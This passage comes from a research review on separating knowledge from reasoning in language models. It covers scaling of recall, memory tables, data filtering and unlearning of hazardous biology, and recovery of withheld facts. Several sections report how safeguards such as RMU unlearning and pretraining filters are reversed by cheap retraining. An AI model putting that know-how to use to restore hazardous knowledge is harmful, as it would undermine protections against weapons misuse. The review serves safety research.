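where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li sorted the questions by difficulty according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. That builds some of the relationship into the test. But size also accounted for 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, though only ten models had published scores.

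Newer models are barely more accurate on these facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require both reasoning and knowledge, it rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently learned to fit more reasoning into the same number of weights, but not more rare facts. This doesn't prove that they have reached a limit, because they may not have tried very hard to add facts that a search engine can easily supply.

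*sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an outside check of the first version of Li's study, flagged about 9% of the study's questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring didn't match Li's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of such closed models, and later revised the questions and the scoring. But the finding that recall at a given model size has not improved over time held up in every check.

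### A small model that is very good at mathematics

Some kinds of reasoning need much less space. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with only 3 billion parameters, which they built at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing pretrained model, on worked solutions from stronger "teacher" models, then used RL to train it on mathematics, programming and science, in that order. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of other models from late 2025 and early 2026. The first two tests are a competition for American school pupils and a set of olympiad-level problems.

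| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

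VibeThinker comes within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on all three tests of mathematics and programming. If both models followed Li's line, VibeThinker would score about 37 points lower on the factual questions. Its programming skill also extends to new problems, as it passed 123 of 128 attempts in contests held in April and May 2026, just before its release.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving problems with checkable answers involves searching, satisfying constraints and correcting errors, and they think a model can compress these skills into a small core that it reuses. Broad knowledge, by contrast, requires many parameters because it has to cover many separate facts and unusual situations.

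Their evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is weak. The only knowledge test they report is GPQA Diamond, where VibeThinker trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 12 points. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is nearly as small, beats VibeThinker by 6 points, so part of the gap must come from training rather than size. GPQA is also a poor measure of stored facts because its scores depend heavily on reasoning. Of the four standard benchmarks Li compared, it had the weakest relationship with model size. A test like SimpleQA would have been much more informative. For now, Li's results support this half of the hypothesis better than VibeThinker's do.

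The first half has better support, but VibeThinker, like other small models that learn from larger ones, isn't an example of reasoning without knowledge. Its base model had already learned from a great deal of code and text, and Xu and colleagues don't name its teacher models. The scores show that a small model can do competition mathematics and hold whatever knowledge that requires.

The skill may also be narrow. Other models trained mainly on mathematics did badly at logic puzzles, and Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker on tasks close to the fields it was trained on. A better test for Drexler's purposes would be to give VibeThinker and a much larger model the same few pages about an invented subject, then ask both questions that take several steps of reasoning. If reasoning fits into a small core, VibeThinker should do about as well as the larger model. If VibeThinker does much worse,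 the larger model's knowledge was probably helping it reason.

### Deleting what few texts use

Researchers can also look for a division between knowledge and reasoning inside a single model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tried to remove memorised text from a model without listing the passages to remove.

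The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a particular direction. A memorised passage has some directions of very high curvature, because a slight change can ruin word-for-word recall, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose a direction that serves a general skill has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while a direction that serves a single memorised passage has a curvature of 50 on that passage and 0 on the others. The averages are 1 and 0.05. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and spare general skills.

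1. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They recorded the signals entering the feed-forward networks' weight matrices and the error signals that training would send back.
2. They split each weight matrix W into simple components, W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ. The curvature of each component is approximately λ_i × μ_j, where λ_i is the strength of the error signals along u_i and μ_j is the strength of the incoming signals along v_j.
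3. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

The table gives the share of its original score that the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
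| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit left logic almost intact and nearly eliminated recitation, which is consistent with a separate reasoning core. But it damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

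Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, such as 7 × 6 = 42. Or it may calculate the answers with precise, specialised machinery that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't show which is correct, because both would rely on directions with low average curvature.

The results for individual facts also suggest that the edit separates rarely used material from widely used material, rather than knowledge from reasoning. The model's accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities barely changed. The ranking of facts by how common they are is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model with different training data.

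The edited model is still far from a reasoner that knows little. It kept at least 74% of its score on questions answered from memory, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text completely, and they warn that further training may bring it back.

### Reasoning as an aid to memory

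Even if facts and reasoning occupy different weights, a model may need both to answer a factual question. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first. Most of the questions, such as one about the name of the tenth king of Nepal, needed no deduction.

Gekhman and colleagues found that all three models they tested reached more correct answers when they reasoned first. When the models were allowed many attempts at each question, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once on one test. Reasoning didn't help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, so it was probably improving the models' recall and not just helping them break hard questions into parts.

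Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% with real reasoning. With many attempts, though, real reasoning did better than any amount of repeated text.

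The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. Gemini got the Nepal question wrong when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the others to the model with reasoning switched off. The model answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king instead.

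This process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the same version of SimpleQA, 41% of final answers were correct when every fact Gemini recalled along the way was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions cause both false recalled facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

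Reasoning can't retrieve a fact that a model never stored. In Li's study, letting models reason first raised their scores on the factual questions by an average of only 2.3 points, and it didn't help on the most obscure questions. But reasoning can retrieve stored facts that seem to be missing, which is another reason for safety testers to allow long reasoning and many attempts.

### Storing facts outside the network

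Instead of searching for a division in an ordinary model, engineers can design one. They have several ways to do this.

- **Retrieval** finds relevant documents in a collection and gives them to the model along with the question.
- **Memory layers** are large stores of trained values inside the model. The network's current state determines which few values it uses.
- **Lookup tables** also hold trained values, but the most recent words of the text determine which ones the model fetches.

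Retrieval comes closest to what Drexler wants, because people control what is in the collection the model searches. But the model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up, and models often guess instead. On Li's founding-year questions, the share of wrong answers reached 37% to 47%.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a lookup table called Engram. The paper illustrates the table's purpose with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier research found that an ordinary model takes about six layers to identify the person. After the first two layers, the model's internal state for the last word represents only the country, and by the fourth it represents a royal title. A table could supply the meaning of such a familiar phrase directly.

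1. At each position, the system takes the last two tokens and the last three, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
2. A fixed formula turns each group of tokens into several row numbers, and the system fetches those rows from the table. There are too many possible groups for each to have its own row, so different phrases sometimes share one.
3. The system checks how well the fetched values fit the context by calculating α = σ(h·k/√d). Here h is the network's current state, k is a vector computed from the fetched values, d is the length of both vectors, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The system first rescales h and k to a standard size.
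4. It multiplies a second vector computed from the fetched values by α and adds the result, after a little smoothing, to the network's state. If the values don't fit the context, α is close to 0 and they have little effect.

*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out that errors in the fetched values can spread to later layers and affect the final answer, so the check in step 3 is useful.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Such models contain many small feed-forward networks and use only a few for each token. One model had 72 of these networks, while the other had 55 and used the parameters this saved for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same amount of computation per token.

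The table helped with reasoning at least as much as with facts. The score on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 50.9% to 55.9%, and on competition mathematics from 28.3% to 30.7%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects it hardly changed (19.2% to 19.4%). Cheng, Tian and colleagues suggest that with the table, the early layers don't have to recognise familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support of this, they found that the internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without it.

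They then switched off the table in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their previous level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, stayed at 81–93% of theirs. This is a much sharper division than Merullo and colleagues found. But the network had always trained with the table, so some of the fall may come from the disruption of losing it rather than from missing facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues therefore concentrate on facts and reading, where the effects were clearest, and draw no conclusion about how well the model reasons without the table.

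The network still answered some factual questions with the table switched off, and nothing in its training forces all facts into the table. The table also holds more than facts, because it responds to stock phrases such as "By the way" as well as to names like "Alexander the Great". Its rows contain numbers, so people can't inspect it by reading it as they could a collection of documents. To keep a particular subject out of the main network, developers would have to direct it elsewhere during training, as some do by putting hazardous knowledge in removable modules.

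### Rare details and common concepts

A piece of knowledge seems easier to separate from reasoning when a model uses it for few other things. A bridge's opening year appears in few texts, and almost nothing else depends on it, so developers can store it elsewhere or delete it without much effect on reasoning. But a model uses the idea of a bridge, and the idea that unsupported things fall, in thousands of contexts. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on common-sense questions fell little after the edit. Common sense therefore seems to depend on many of the same widely used directions as logic, or at least this method can't separate them.

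A model can know one fact about a subject but not another. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study correctly answered 73% of questions about names and 47% of questions about founding years. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li suggests that a model needs to see each individual fact often enough to learn it, and that many texts mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened.

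This should help with Drexler's example of an attack on a power grid, which would depend on details of that grid that a model rarely needs for anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant's goal of systems that know nothing about what people value looks harder to reach, because human motives matter in so many texts that knowledge of them may be among the hardest to remove from a language model. Other dangerous knowledge combines rarely used details with widely used facts. Instructions for making a toxin, for example, might include exact quantities that appear in only a handful of papers, along with ordinary chemistry that a model uses to answer thousands of harmless questions.

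## Can dangerous knowledge be left out without lowering general ability?

Developers already try to keep certain kinds of dangerous knowledge out of language models, either by filtering the training data or by unlearning. They want an ordinary model that lacks one hazardous subject, whereas Drexler wants a system that knows little. Since hazardous subjects overlap with harmless ones, removing one could lower the model's ability elsewhere. The removal also has to last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to put the knowledge back with further training.

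### A keyword list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage filter on biology that experts consider related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

1. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject, and the team kept 6,178 that were common in these papers relative to other biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, which requires only a text search.
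2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examines the rest. It estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops those above a threshold.

The second stage is needed because the first, a keyword list, also flags many harmless documents, which might include a page advising people to cover their coughs. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Running both stages took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

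O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter dropped everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage with more scientific text. Their weak filter added the classifier in the final stage and dropped only 5.0% of documents there. The table gives the scores they reported, in per cent.

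| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday situations | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

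Guessing scores about 25% on the first three tests. In the second test, the four answers never appear together, so the model can't compare them for clues. The strong filter reduced the score on this test to chance, but on the ordinary multiple-choice test both filtered models kept at least half of their advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may not come from knowledge. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

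General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1, and some of that drop may be on MMLU's biology questions.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the withheld subject, and the models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected only after pretraining. The researchers concede that 305 million tokens isn't a lot, about 0.06% of the original training. They think good text would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the expert collection they used, along with similar collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create.

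Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out abusive text sometimes left models easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

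### A third of what?

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers report that filtering reduced a model's score on hazardous questions by "33% relative". The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 points. But guessing scores 25% on this test, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance:

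(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

Measuring from chance is reasonable, because a model that knows nothing can still reach that score by guessing. But this model started so close to chance that small errors make a large difference. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41% if both scores were off by that much in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues also chose this result from several filter settings, so it may slightly overstate the reduction. At that setting, they found no significant loss on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, the subjects that stricter settings hurt most.

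Their choice of classifier shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data. They first tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best was a large model that followed written instructions about what counted as harmful. But when they used it to double-check the choices of a smaller, specially trained classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. The invented documents were probably too different from real web pages to show how well the classifier would work on them. They therefore used the smaller classifier alone.

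### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the whole document. Even short passages can teach a model something. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from French phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the nearest harmless one. Their classifier looks at the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. It should mark all of a phrase like "insert the catheter", not just the last word. One version of the method lets the model read the marked tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, while the other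 replaces them with a blank symbol.

The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. The largest model trained with blanks did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

These figures are easier to interpret as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it comparable to one with about 21 million. That is smaller than any of their main models, so the 7,000-fold figure probably comes from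 extrapolating a trend. The figure also measures how well the model predicts words that the filter specifically hid. But the models trained on filtered data did lose medical knowledge, since they also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The token filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. When Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters that reduced medical ability equally, the token filter did less harm to ability in biology. But when they deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

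### Why unlearning rarely lasts

Unlearning takes less compute than filtering because a developer can apply it to a finished model. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject pushes its internal state in a random direction. It also keeps the model's internal state on other text close to what it was. The model then answers questions on the unwanted subject badly, but it may still hold the knowledge.

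In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, and its score on hazard-related biology fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science sections removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. The model can hardly have learned that much biology from text with so little biology in it, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

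In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) explain why unlearned knowledge comes back so easily. They studied the directions in which a model's internal activity varies when it processes hazardous text. The strongest directions, where activity varies most, represent common words and the field's general vocabulary, while weaker ones represent particular facts. In one model, the 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text. Standard unlearning methods and retraining both concentrate their changes in these shared directions, so unlearning damages useful abilities and retraining easily reverses it. Merullo and colleagues found a similar divide between widely used and rarely used directions.

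Sondej and colleagues restricted their unlearning method to the weaker directions. After retraining the models, they compared how much each method still lowered the probability of the right answers. Their method's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best alternative, and it kept general knowledge scores within 2% of the original. Retraining had almost undone some of the alternatives, so even a large multiple may be a modest reduction. But the result shows that unlearning can be harder to reverse than it usually is.

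A developer can also train against a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting them. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on the right answers to test questions. The last column shows how much medical text the model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

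| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Every method did some harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Suppression did the least harm relative to its effect on medical knowledge, and undoing it took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone. The token filter removed more medical knowledge than the document filter, but the ratio of biology lost to medicine lost was almost the same for both, so the token filter showed little of the advantage that Rathi and Radford found.

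Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining, the suppressed model became no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered one. We also can't compare these token counts directly with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, because they used larger models and tested question answering instead of text prediction.

### Putting knowledge in removable parts

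Filtering and unlearning both make a model less useful to, say, a vaccine laboratory. If the hazardous knowledge sat in a separate part of the network, a developer could keep that part for trusted users and remove it for everyone else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) separates the knowledge with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject before training begins, then treats three kinds of text differently.

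1. Text that a classifier confidently labels as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
2. For some of the text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network has to manage without it.
3. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. This method works well even when some labels are wrong, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 1 million tokens of it.

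They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using masking to remove biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same 92 million, but the masked model kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Training with masking took about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

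Gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain small feed-forward networks called experts. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from those the model used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on ordinary text. The component that assigns tokens to experts learned to send hazardous text to the new ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

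The table compares this method with RMU alone on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before and after the fine-tuning on general instructions. Scores are in per cent.

| Model | Hazard-related biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 → 84.0 | 82.4 → 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 82.4 → 82.0 |
| Removable experts | 32.4 → 42.8 | 77.2 → 78.7 |

The removal was deeper and lasted much better, but the two methods were tested differently. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model with the new experts still attached to absorb any hazardous knowledge, then removed the experts. This shows that a developer can keep improving the model before releasing it, but not that the released model would resist retraining by somebody else, who wouldn't have the extra experts.

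The method also lowered general ability by more than its headline figure. Jin and colleagues report that removing the experts lowers the MMLU score by less than 3 points, but that compares two versions of the altered model. Compared with the original, the score fell by 5.2 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57% to 75% of the loss across the three models they tested. For Qwen, that implies a fall of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects and only 1.5 to 2.6 points in the others.

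The models mostly kept their ability to reason after losing dangerous knowledge. Removing knowledge of biology lowered Qwen's score on school mathematics from 85.8% to 83.3%. Removing knowledge of computer attacks from Google's Gemma 4 lowered its mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%, but further general fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%. The skill evidently wasn't stored with the hazardous knowledge, because general fine-tuning could hardly have restored it so fully if it had been.

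### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Their developers often filter viral sequences out of the training data, but this works less well as a safeguard than filtering text does.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering viral proteins out of the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins the gain was almost identical, at 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. The filter was therefore very selective,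 though most of its effect was on a single family of viruses.

However, further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would also cost less than $100 in computing. Since computing is inexpensive in both cases, biological models probably differ in how easily the missing data can be obtained. Protein sequences are already in public databases in a form that a model can use, whereas good text about a hazardous subject may take experts to assemble.

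A genetic sequence is also easier to infer from related sequences than an arbitrary fact is from related facts. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe tests of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. After less than an hour of further training on related viruses, the model could predict the excluded viruses' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Even without further training, its internal activity could be used to predict the effects of mutations about as well as a different model that had no such filter. Evolution reuses the same chemistry and often the same genes, so part of the withheld knowledge could be derived from the remaining data. But Wei and colleagues add that the predictions, with a correlation of only about 0.2, are too weak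 to help an attacker much.

### Small models and tests of recall

The evidence that filtering leaves general ability intact comes mostly from weak models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while Qwen3.5 scores 82%. If a model can't do advanced chemistry even without filtering, testing it can't tell us whether a filter would damage that ability. Jin and colleagues worked with much stronger models, but they removed knowledge the models already had, so their results don't show what happens when a strong model never learns it.

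Rathi and Radford found that filtering slows learning of the unwanted subject more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found larger effects in larger protein models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

Larger models might also lose more from filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough computation, models do best with no filter. Removing a hazardous subject is a different task, and a developer might accept a small loss to do it. But if large models can learn from text that is nearly useless to small ones, discarding 8% of documents may reduce their general ability more than the tests on small models suggest.

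The tests are also limited, since most of them ask for a fact, a plausible continuation or the right option from a short list. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that current evaluations focus more on knowledge than on capabilities. A filter for hazardous virology could leave a model's score on basic biology questions unchanged and still make it worse at working out why a vaccine trial failed, which requires linking many ideas from nearby fields. None of these experiments included that kind of problem.

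In a better experiment, researchers would train two large models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same reinforcement learning. They could then test both on hard immunology problems, first without help and then with every necessary fact in the prompt. If the filtered model did worse only without help, the filter would have removed facts without harming its reasoning. If it still did worse with the facts provided, the filter would have damaged its reasoning in that field, and supplying knowledge later, as Drexler proposes, wouldn't fully repair the loss.

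### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford say that most leading companies use basic data filtering as a safety measure. The companies reveal little about how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several had published and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticized model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, for similar gaps. The cards often omit how much data the developers filtered and how much computation they used to do it.

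Some current filters don't target dangerous science. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and says that filters for individual harms will come later. Developers of biological models have been more specific. For example, Evo 2's developers state that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

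Without details of how the training data was filtered, outsiders can't tell why a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. The model may never have learned the subject, or it may have learned to refuse such questions. Only a lack of knowledge is likely to survive much retraining. Developers could settle this by publishing the share of documents they removed, their filter's error rates, and the model's scores in neighbouring subjects with and without the filter. For the largest models, a full comparison would mean paying for a second training run, but comparing two smaller models, trained on the same data with and without the filter, would still be informative.

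## Can a strong reasoner recover knowledge that was withheld?

Filtering the training data keeps knowledge of a subject from a model only if the model can't recover it later. A model might infer the missing facts from what it still knows, read them in its prompt or in search results, or discover them by trial and error. Better reasoning helps a lot when the facts can be derived from what the model knows. Contingent facts, which could have been otherwise, require outside evidence, and reasoning helps recover them mainly by making good use of that evidence.

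### A city without a name

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no single training document states. They gave five well-known cities meaningless labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a place the model knew. For example, a statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known places were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained small errors so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

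A person with a globe could solve this puzzle by drawing circles. The distance from Sydney puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A circle around a second known place usually crosses the first at two points, and a third circle shows which is right. But the model never saw the statements together. Treutlein and colleagues questioned it with none of them in the prompt and did not let it write out any reasoning. It still named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

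Another experiment required the models to combine many more clues. Treutlein and colleagues trained some models on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Using the probabilities the models later gave, the researchers correctly identified the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

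Performance on other tasks was uneven. The models often failed to describe more complex mathematical functions, and did poorly when the training examples came from two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous facts, because that would take much more complicated inference. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which they tested both, so their conclusion may not apply to today's models.

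A more lasting limit of the city experiment is that the model already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, and lacked only the link between Paris and a label. A model that had never read about Paris could still have calculated the city's position, but no set of distances implies the name "Paris" or anything about its food. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a missing connection between things it already knows about. A filter that removes every statement of a connection but keeps plenty of text about the two things connected may not hide the connection for long.

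New words show the same limit. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on Korean words that came into use after the models' training data ended. Proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of the words whose parts clearly suggest their meaning, 4.8% of those whose parts give some help, and 1.9% of those whose parts give little. An English speaker could work out "doomscrolling" from its parts, but not "rizz". Vocabulary is a standard example of contingent knowledge, but some of it can be derived because people often build new words from old ones.

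### Models that stop in 1930

A model trained only on old texts lacks knowledge of later periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. If talkie gets something right about a later period, it must have inferred it, unless later text has leaked into its training data.

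Some of the withheld text leaked into the training data. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and a smaller version could list laws that President Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. Such information can get in through a book catalogued under the wrong date or an old book with a modern introduction. *Introducing talkie* describes an automatic filter for anachronisms, which evidently missed some.

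*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to check whether text from after a model's cutoff leaked into its training data. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. Wrong answers are evidence against one only if the model can recall earlier events, since a model that knew no history would also get the later ones wrong. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to act like a historical one doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, so researchers can't use this as a substitute for training a historical model.

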